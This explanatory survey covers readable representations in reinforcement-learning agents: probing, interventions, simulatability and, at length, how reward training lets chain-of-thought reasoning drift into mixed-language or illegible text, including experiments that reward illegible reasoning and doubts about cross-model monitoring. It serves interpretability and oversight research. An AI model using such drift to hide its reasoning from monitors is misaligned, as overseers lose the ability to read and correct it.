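# Can readable, modular representations be recovered from agents that learn by experience?

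## The question, its terms and the tests for an answer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Agents trained this way have equalled or beaten human players at backgammon, Go, chess and poker, and developers now use the same method to teach language models to reason. Because the reward depends on what an agent achieves and not on whether anyone can understand its internal workings, an agent can become very good at a task while its builders have little idea how it decides. Researchers have tried to read such agents after training and to build agents that people can read from the start. Either approach may fail, and either may make the agent perform worse.

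### From observation to action

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal description. The environment is a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, R). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and R gives the reward for that step. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and usually makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

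For a small problem, the policy can be a table with one action for each state. Most interesting problems have far too many states for that, so the policy is a neural network. The observation enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces a score for every available action. The numbers in between are called activations.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from 250 million moves. The agent receives seven numbers for each square as its observation. Three layers process this information in three passes before every move, and each layer keeps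 32 activations per square, or 2,048 for the whole board. The agent then moves up, down, left or right. Nobody specified what any of those activations should stand for. The arrangement that emerged from training is the agent's internal code, the way it represents information between observation and action.

An experiential agent learns mainly from the results of its own actions rather than from human examples. The Sokoban player learns only this way. A language model that trains first on human text and then on reward is a mixed case, and human writing has shaped its representations before the reward training starts.

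### Silver and Sutton's argument

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint of a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known case for moving further towards experience. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that systems that imitate people have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve them, and that imitation cannot produce knowledge people do not yet have. An agent that acts in the world generates new data, which get better as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof checker.

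Silver and Sutton also argue that rewards should come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or measured strength for an agent that designs materials. A person who judges actions in advance can approve only strategies whose merit that person can see, which limits what the agent can discover.

They apply the same reasoning to thought. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, but they consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for this. "More efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist," they write, and a system that learns from experience could find them. An agent that learns to reason from humans also inherits their mistakes. If trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and only contact with the world would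 have corrected it.

The essay offers no proof and little direct evidence for its claim that a better medium "surely" exists. Its only example at this point is AlphaProof, cited because it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But a formal proof checker accepts only statements in a notation that people designed, and a person can inspect each step of the resulting proof. A system can evidently search in ways unfamiliar to people and still produce results in a notation they can read.

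Silver and Sutton's list of non-human languages includes symbolic, distributed, continuous and differentiable computations. The last three describe ordinary activations, which are hard to read. A distributed code spreads one piece of information over many numbers, a continuous code varies smoothly instead of using separate items like words, and a differentiable code permits the small calculated adjustments by which neural networks learn. Symbolic computation, however, manipulates discrete symbols by rules, as in algebra, logic or a computer program, and people have centuries of practice in reading such symbols. So even if the argument is right, it predicts codes that differ from human language but does not settle whether people could learn to read them.

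In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton concede that leaving human modes of thinking behind "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret", but they offer no remedy. They list several safety benefits: an agent could notice human distress, people could correct its reward function as they go, and physical experiments take time. None of these would require anyone to read the agent's internal representations.

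### Where an unreadable code can sit

A representation is readable when a person can say what it stands for and predict the effects of changing it. It is opaque when current methods do not allow this, though better methods might.

The most obvious opaque code is in the activations, which every neural agent has and which come with no guide to their meaning. The messages that agents send one another can also be opaque. If agents train together and the reward depends only on their joint success, a signal can come to mean whatever is useful to the group, and an outsider who intercepts every message may still understand none of them. The chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer, is more misleading. It begins as ordinary language because the model learned from human text, but further training on reward can change how the model uses words,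 which is known as language drift. A reader may then keep reading the words in their old sense without noticing the change.

Researchers have to find the units of meaning in an agent's activations before they can translate them. Messages and written text are already divided into symbols, but researchers still need to check a symbol's apparent meaning against how the agent uses it.

### Recovering a code and imposing one

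People use the phrase "making an agent interpretable" for both recovering a representation and imposing one. A recovered representation is a readable description of what the agent learned, confirmed by tests on that agent. An example would be showing that certain activations in the Sokoban player stand for the direction of the next push. An imposed representation is a vocabulary or structure that people chose and built in. One example is a concept layer, where each unit stands for a concept that people have named and the decision must pass through these units. Another is a symbolic policy, which consists of logical rules, a decision tree or a program.

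Building a readable controller does not by itself explain the network it was trained to copy. Kohler and colleagues trained small programs to copy the actions of neural network experts. Reading such a program shows how the program works, but it is evidence about the expert only insofar as the two choose the same actions. Even if they always agreed, the network could compute those actions quite differently. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the network is doing, but hardly at all to someone who only needs a controller they can inspect, because they can deploy the program and discard the network.

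Imposing a vocabulary also conflicts with a view that Sutton has held for years. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that the big advances in AI came from general learning methods with massive computing power, and that attempts to build in human insight eventually lost out. If that is right, a layer of human concepts should hold an agent back. Researchers can measure whether it does, and by how much, on each task.

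A modular network divides into parts that interact little with each other and each do a distinct job. Designers can set these divisions before training, or analysts can look for divisions that arose during it. Either way, someone still has to find out what each part does.

One difficulty with recovery is that the agent may not have the concepts people look for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some machine concepts outside the human set. They suspect that even the concepts in the overlap differ on close inspection. They cite AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which greatly surprised top players, and say nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. They also cite earlier work in which researchers extracted new concepts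 from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. That is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but it is weak evidence of what a typical overseer could learn, because the grandmasters were among the strongest players alive.

Familiar names for machine concepts can mislead. When OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues warn that such names lead people to assume the unit matches the human notion, and they propose coining new words for machine concepts instead. They argue that superhuman systems are more likely to move away from human concepts than towards them, since by definition such systems do things people do not know how to do. An opponent could argue that larger models will converge on human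 concepts. The question remains unsettled, and Hewitt and colleagues say openly that they assume human and machine concepts differ.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from an agent's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer k by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The score is lₖ = wₖ · g, where wₖ is the list of weights for answer k and g is the list of activations. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, how the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They took the correct answers from the agent's later moves, so the probe had to predict future behaviour from present activations. A probe that used the activations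 for one square had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers.

A probe may be accurate because it learned the task itself, using the representation only as raw material. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, which represents words as lists of numbers, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can score well only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

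A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech, but also 92.8 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2 percent, but reached only 71.2 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe exploited something irrelevant, but low selectivity does not show that the property is missing.

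Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's version forces a word like "love" to keep a single tag, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The ideal way to solve such a task is pure memorisation, so the control does not look much like language. A reasonable response is to design the control to rule out whichever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether a patch, a transplant of internal states, will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still outscore the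 control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For a game-playing agent, the most likely shortcut is the observation, because the board itself reveals a lot about where the boxes will go. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board. The probes on activations did far better, so the network had computed something that a linear probe could not get from the raw board.

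Even then, the agent may not use the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one simple model recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.2 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the same type of model trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations. With randomly initialized ones, accuracy for this type of model fell to about 60 percent, still above chance. In agents that act, too, a network passes along much of its input, and a probe can detect this information whether or not any action depends on it.

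Poor probe results also need careful interpretation, because a linear probe will miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probing is far from an open-ended method, since it cannot yield a proposition that the researcher did not anticipate. Even many successful probes may therefore miss the most unusual part of an agent's representations.

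### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers test whether an agent uses an internal representation by changing it and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. For example, if certain activations in a model that plays Othello seem to mean "black tile on e4", researchers can change them to the pattern for "white tile on e4" and check whether the model's moves fit the altered board.

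Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights that a probe had learned for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried 200 levels in which the agent itself had to take the long route and 200 in which a box had to.

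Interventions at the third layer made the agent take its detour in 98.8 percent of cases and push the box along the longer path in 80.6 percent. With random weights of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 percent. This comparison is essential because even a meaningless disturbance can produce the intended behavior and easily be mistaken for control. The evidence is weaker for the box intervention at the first layer, which worked in 56.2 percent of cases, against 31.5 percent for random weights.

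Interventions can mislead when they push activations outside the range that the network produces in normal operation, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports many common methods do. This is sometimes harmless, but the altered activations can also trigger normally inactive pathways that happen to produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. They can also cause changes that appear only in other situations. The demonstrations of harm are synthetic, so they show that the problem is possible but not how often it affects real experiments. A successful intervention is still much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the representation can drive behaviour, though it leaves some doubt about whether the representation does so in normal operation.

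### Simulatability

Simulatability is whether a person can predict the agent's decision by following the description, whereas probes and interventions examine the network itself. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict version in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one decision. A large decision tree can need little work per decision, because each decision follows a single path from root to leaf. He also concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

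Kohler and colleagues turned Lipton's distinction into measurements that need no human subjects. They rewrote policies as plain step-by-step Python programs, then measured how long each took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Trees were more readable than neural networks when judged by time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. Both measurements are stand-ins for readability, since a short program scores well on both even if its variables mean nothing to the reader.

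Testing people directly is more convincing but more expensive. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), collected over 2,100 responses in two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing full readability, which includes knowing what a change will do.

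People often do badly at predicting a model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed before predicting its output themselves. They did slightly better than guessing, and the explanations did not help. This held even for linear models, which are considered inherently readable.

Some researchers now use language models instead of people as simulators, which try to predict another model's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The original model had classified half of the test texts correctly and half wrongly, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match it 50 percent of the time. Simulators that saw no explanations and no examples still matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets.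 They must therefore have reproduced at least 40 percent of its errors, presumably because different models make the same mistakes on the same texts. When the researchers hid the names of the classes to block this shortcut, the highest-scoring "explanation" merely named the predicted class, which revealed the hidden labels.

Any test on agents has the same problem, because a person who plays Sokoban well can guess many of a competent agent's moves without any description of it. The informative cases are those where the agent errs or does something unusual, which is why Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors. Even when a description does help people predict behaviour, it may misdescribe the mechanism, so simulatability alone cannot show that a readable account was recovered from the agent.

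### Comparison at equal performance

A readable agent that performs badly doesn't answer the question, since it is easy to write a simple policy that fails. A fair test either compares the readability of systems that perform equally well, or measures how much worse a readable system performs than an unconstrained one on the same task.

Raw scores make poor material for this, because every game has its own scale. Kohler and colleagues normalise each score between that of a random agent and that of an expert. The share of performance kept follows the same idea:

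share kept = (readable − random) / (unconstrained − random)

Suppose a readable policy scores 810, the unconstrained network 900 and an agent that acts at random 100. The share kept is (810 − 100) / (900 − 100) = 710/800, or about 0.89. The performance gap is 90 points, about 11 percent of the network's gain over the random agent.

Here the plain ratio 810/900 would have given 0.90, almost the same. If the random agent scored 700, the plain ratio would still be 0.90, but the share kept would drop to 110/200, or 0.55, because the random agent would also earn most of the 810 points. The plain ratio makes no sense in tasks where scores are negative, as in several standard control problems.

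The share can exceed 1. Kohler and colleagues found that more readable policies do not always get less reward and sometimes get more, and that no class of policy gives the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. But none of their small policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose state has 180 dimensions.

A high share means less if the unconstrained agent was poorly trained, and the figure becomes unstable when that agent barely beats the random one. The share also depends on what each policy receives as input. Kohler and colleagues ran their Atari comparisons on versions of the games that describe the screen as a set of objects, so the readable policies did not have to process raw pixels. The share is also an average, and two policies with the same mean reward can fail in different situations. For a controller in a hospital or a vehicle, the rare failures may matter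 more than the 11 percent.

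## Why training on reward lets written reasoning drift from ordinary language

After a language model has learned to write from human text, developers train it further to improve its answers, using imitation, reward or both. Only imitation trains the model to write each step of its reasoning the way people do.

Imitation at this stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a human solution continues with "grooming" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7. Training lowers the total penalty, so every word of the example moves the model towards human usage.

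In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the model writes its own reasoning and a program checks the final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. DeepSeek-AI used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in their designated places. Neither part depended on how readable the reasoning was. DeepSeek left out human worked solutions because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Silver and Sutton make the same argument for learning from experience.

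For each question, the training algorithm sampled 16 outputs from the model. It then gave each output an advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, where r is the output's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If correct outputs get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the correct outputs have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes the whole text of a correct output more likely, including any filler, odd phrasing or misused words.

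Reward therefore shapes the reasoning indirectly. The model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones, so training reinforces text that more often leads this particular model to a correct answer, whether or not a person can follow it.

DeepSeek also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps of training, the penalty discouraged sudden changes but did little to keep the model near its starting point.

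R1-Zero's accuracy on a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek also reported that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

### Mixed languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) investigated which stage of training produces this mixing by giving related models the same 500 mathematics problems in English and Chinese. In the Qwen family, a model with only its initial training on text switched languages on 14.8 percent of the Chinese problems. After fine-tuning on human examples and preferences, the figure was 8.8 percent. For QwQ-32B-Preview, which had also trained on verifiable reward, it was 77.4 percent. That model almost never switched languages on the English problems.

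The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9 percent of the Chinese problems, slightly more than the 8.4 percent of a DeepSeek model without this kind of training. The later R1 switched on 27.1 percent, even though DeepSeek had added a reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's low figure may come from their test, which always took the model's most probable next token.

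More direct evidence comes from a smaller model whose successive training versions could be compared. The model mixed languages more as reward training went on, and within groups of sampled outputs, those that mixed languages scored higher than those in one language. The algorithm therefore reinforced mixing, although nobody had asked for it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also reports that models tend to give the final answer in the language of the question even when the reasoning before it is mixed. One would expect this from training that checks only the answer.

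Mixing languages can raise or lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues blocked all English words in answers to the Chinese problems, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved its accuracy. The test is also harsh, because the model never trained under this restriction and might have adapted to it if it had.

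A bilingual reader can follow most of these mixed-language traces. One, for example, uses the Chinese word for "similar" and the English word "triangles", both with their usual meanings. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, therefore doubt that language mixing is always genuine drift, since bilingual people do it too. Their October 2026 preprint is the most direct attempt so far to explain when reward changes a model's language and to prove that it must.

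### A measure of drift

Sullivan and Koller define a model's drift as its distance from human language. For a question x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the reasoning z followed by the answer y. Let π(z, y | x) be the probability that the model would. The drift is

LD(π) = E over x of D(P ‖ π), where D(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ].

The sum runs over all possible pairs of reasoning and answer, and E is the average over the questions people ask. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and infinite when the model gives zero probability to something a person might write. Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller treat human language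 as a fixed but unknown point.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Each term here is weighted by the human probability, so drift is large when the model gives low probability to text that people commonly write. It is much less sensitive to text that the model writes and people do not. Suppose a model writes like a person half of the time and produces gibberish the other half. It still gives every human text at least half the probability it has in human writing, so its drift is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

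### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that training on verifiable reward permits unlimited drift from ordinary language. To prove it, they imagine a policy that answers every question correctly but always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write. They mix a growing share of this policy into the starting model. The reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, while the drift grows without limit.

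The second theorem puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift during supervised fine-tuning. The human examples come from a fixed distribution, and Sullivan and Koller assume that training never makes the model fit them worse. This rules out a model that gives almost no probability to ordinary solutions, because it would fit the examples very badly. But the limit depends on the examples, and a model trained to imitate strange text will write strangely. The limit may also be extremely high, because it grows with the largest ratio of a complete text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. This ratio can be enormous for texts of several hundred tokens.

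Neither theorem predicts which method will cause more drift in a real training run. The first covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences with jumps that no algorithm would make. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that fine-tuning on examples could produce more drift than training on reward for the same task.

The paper's third theorem makes the stronger claim that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The proof starts from the best possible policy, which for each question gives all its probability to the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and this policy gives those answers zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into the best model within some drift limit produces a model that earns more reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, or the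 first model would not have been the best within it.

### Readable text with a high drift score

In the third proof, drift becomes infinite only because the perfect policy never gives a wrong answer, so the proof does not depend on the reasoning being unreadable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all of the drift can come from the answers, with the reasoning text unchanged, but maintain that this "still undeniably constitutes language drift".

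The measure also rises when a model merely becomes consistent. Suppose people solve a certain equation by two methods, each half of the time, and a model uses one of them with probability 0.999. Its drift is

0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.999) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ −0.35 + 3.11 = 2.76 nats.

A person can read this model's solutions as easily as before, but its drift score is four times the maximum for the model that produces gibberish half of the time. The drift score approaches infinity as the probability of the favoured method approaches 1.

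Sullivan and Koller defend their interpretation with the example of a difficult task that people mostly get wrong. They argue that a model that kept the usual human reasoning but gave correct answers would be attaching correct answers to incorrect reasoning, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. But a model could instead write the way people write when they succeed. Suppose one human attempt in ten is correct. A model could draw 99.9 percent of its outputs from those correct attempts and the rest from human attempts in general. It would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time with a drift of about 6 nats, and a person could have written every output.

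Their argument is stronger when almost no human attempts succeed, because the model then has to produce reasoning that people do not. But it can still express new reasoning in an existing language, as AlphaProof's proofs show.

The third theorem therefore establishes a trade-off between reward and this measure of drift, which does not measure readability. Sullivan and Koller's abstract goes further and suggests that keeping a chain of thought readable must reduce performance at the frontier. They state that they do not know how steep the trade-off is, and that on some tasks very little drift may be enough for good performance. They did not test the third theorem experimentally.

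When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for language consistency, that is, for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model in which a reward for accuracy alone destroyed language consistency, and adding a consistency reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that rewarding consistency does not necessarily reduce performance.

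### How far reward moves a model in practice

Even if reward permits unlimited drift, training on it can move a model less than imitation does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models by imitation and by reward, without penalizing movement away from the starting model. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained on reward kept far more of their earlier abilities.

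The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment that the researchers could run to completion, and 71 percent in the language models. Reward training improved performance with much less divergence.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods. Two learned from outputs the model had just produced, and two from outputs collected elsewhere. Within each pair, one method also learned from incorrect outputs and the other did not. The source of the outputs made the difference, while learning from incorrect ones mattered little. A model that learns from its own outputs can only reinforce text it already had some chance of writing, whereas external examples can move it far from its starting point.

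Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where every output is either right or wrong, reward training converges on the always-right policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent it, that policy is the starting model with its wrong outputs removed and the relative frequencies of its right outputs unchanged. Its reasoning is as readable as the starting model's successful reasoning was. But its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's measure, because it gives wrong outputs zero probability.

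These experiments measured distance from the starting model, which is different from distance from human language. A model fine-tuned on clear human solutions, for example, may move far from its starting point and become easier to read. But since the starting model learned from human text, training that stays close to it leaves less room for a private language to develop. The experiments used models of moderate size, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for the largest ones.

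Filtering also depends on the starting model producing enough correct outputs to reinforce. If it almost never solves a task, training has to build new behaviour from rare successes. Sullivan and Koller use this to reconcile their work with *RL's Razor*. They propose that reward changes a model's language mainly on tasks that are new to it, where unusual wording arises as a side effect of the search for new behaviour. On familiar tasks, they suggest, reward draws out solutions the model could already write, in the language it already used.

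### The GSM8K experiment

Sullivan and Koller tested this idea on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They used three small models that had learned only to continue text, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model by imitation and by reward, with five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in total.

Since nobody can calculate the human distribution, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They adapted the test partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from its beginning to nine tenths of its length. Three small models trained to follow instructions then read each fragment and guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the original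 model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

Sullivan and Koller plotted the success of these guesses against the length of the fragment and compared the curves for reward and imitation. The last two columns of the table give the area between the curves. A negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after training on reward than after imitation. Because the two methods reached different accuracies, they repeated the comparison with versions of the models that performed about equally well.

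| Model | Accuracy before training (first answer / last answer) | Accuracy after reward | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

There are two accuracies before training because the untrained models, after answering, invented further questions and answered those too. The reward depended on the last answer, so Qwen often got the real question right and then lost the credit by continuing. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems before training, so they had to learn new behaviour, and it was their reasoning that became harder to follow.

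This fits the novelty explanation, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the task was familiar to only one of them. Qwen is also larger than the other two and had different initial training, and either difference might explain its result. A better test would vary how familiar the task is to a single model.

The score depends on more than strange language, because a reader may also guess wrongly when the reasoning contains a mistake or its decisive step comes late. In one of the published examples, Llama adds 80 and 160 sheep and calls the result, 240, the total for three cities, then adds the third city's 20 sheep to reach the correct answer of 260. In another, it calls the $100 price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". These phrases no longer refer to what they normally would, but the drift is mild, since a person can still read every sentence. Sullivan and Koller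 note that their small models never became as illegible as some frontier models.

They also found that the slightly odd text was part of how the models reached their answers. Replacing it with reasoning of similar length from a different problem made the model's original answer much less probable in every set of runs.

In a further test, models trained by the same method from different seeds read one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained on reward were worse at following one another than those trained on human examples, with differences (reward minus imitation) of −0.17 and −0.09. For Qwen the difference was +0.56. The Llama result suggests that reward did not lead all the Llama runs to the same private language, since they would then have understood one another well.

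Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, and that a model might be unable to monitor another even if both had the same training. The first conclusion is plausible, though the comparison favours imitation, because all the imitation runs learned from the same written solutions. Supporting the second would require evidence from larger models and more severe drift than this experiment produced. The result resembles the codes that groups of agents invent from scratch, which also depend on accidents of training.

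### Illegible reasoning in larger models

The best-known study of severe cases is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* by Jose (2025). Sullivan and Koller report that Jose found passages in frontier models' reasoning that look like nonsense to people, and that accuracy fell considerably when he removed them. They infer that such text is still useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

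Part of that evidence has since weakened. DeepSeek released R1's parameters, so other companies can run the model on their own servers, and Jose had used one of these companies. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment using a different company. R1 answered each of 100 difficult science questions three times, and another language model graded how illegible its reasoning was. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. No answer scored above 5 in the repeat, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4 percent scored above 7.

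The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 percent. On the questions where the first company's version of R1 had been most illegible, it was wrong 78 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the second company's version. Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is a faulty installation at the first company, which would mean that much of the gibberish came from a technical error rather than from training.

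Jose replied that this was convincing and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He still found some other results interesting, including signs that models make some use of their illegible text. To test whether legibility correlates with accuracy, he had generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions. There was very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions more legible reasoning was associated with either higher or lower accuracy.

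The removal result and the missing correlation are compatible. A model may do worse when it loses a garbled passage halfway through its reasoning, even though a clear passage would have served it equally well. Jose argues similarly in his reply that illegible reasoning can help a model and still be worse than legible reasoning it could have used. So the drop in accuracy does not show what Silver and Sutton's argument would suggest, that gibberish is a better medium for reasoning than clear language.

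A drop in accuracy after removing a passage may not even show that the passage carried information. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* points out that models don't normally continue from a chain of thought with parts missing, and that this alone could reduce accuracy. As a fairer test, it proposes training two copies of the starting model, one on complete outputs and one on the same outputs without the gibberish, and comparing their performance.

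In the same project, researchers tried to produce reasoning that was illegible but useful, using small models derived from R1. When they made the sampling very random during training and rewarded variety, the models scattered foreign words and fragments of computer code through their reasoning, while accuracy held steady or rose. But the steps needed for the answer remained in plain English between the fragments. Some of the same odd tokens appeared in independent runs, which suggests that at least this kind of drift is not unique to each run.

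They also rewarded the models directly for KL divergence from the starting model. Many outputs solved the problem in clear language and then repeated meaningless symbols for hundreds of tokens. Repeating symbols is the easiest way to increase the divergence without risking the answer, and it doesn't hide any reasoning. When sampling was less random, the outputs often stayed fully legible despite the same incentive.

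Another attempt, *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, went further by rewarding a model of 1.5 billion parameters for unreadable reasoning as well as for correct answers to mathematics problems, over as many as 4 million generated outputs. Even the longest illegible runs performed far worse than very short legible ones. At this scale, a useful private code is evidently hard to learn even when the model is directly rewarded for illegibility.

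Larger models may be more capable of this drift. Sullivan and Koller quote part of an internal trace of OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the research organisation METR, in which the phrase "Ear illusions" stands alone between remarks about writing code. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, though sceptical about R1, reports that reasoning by OpenAI's o3 typically starts out strange but legible and soon becomes much stranger. A badly configured outside server cannot explain these cases, since OpenAI runs the models itself. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how hard it is to reproduce such behaviour in open models, where researchers could delete passages and retrain the model to find out whether the strange words do anything.

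## Codes that agents invent to communicate with each other

Years before language drift became a concern in reasoning models, researchers observed small neural networks inventing codes to communicate with each other. The networks had never seen human language. Researchers gave them a task that took two networks to solve, a set of symbols without meanings, and a reward for joint success.

### The referential game

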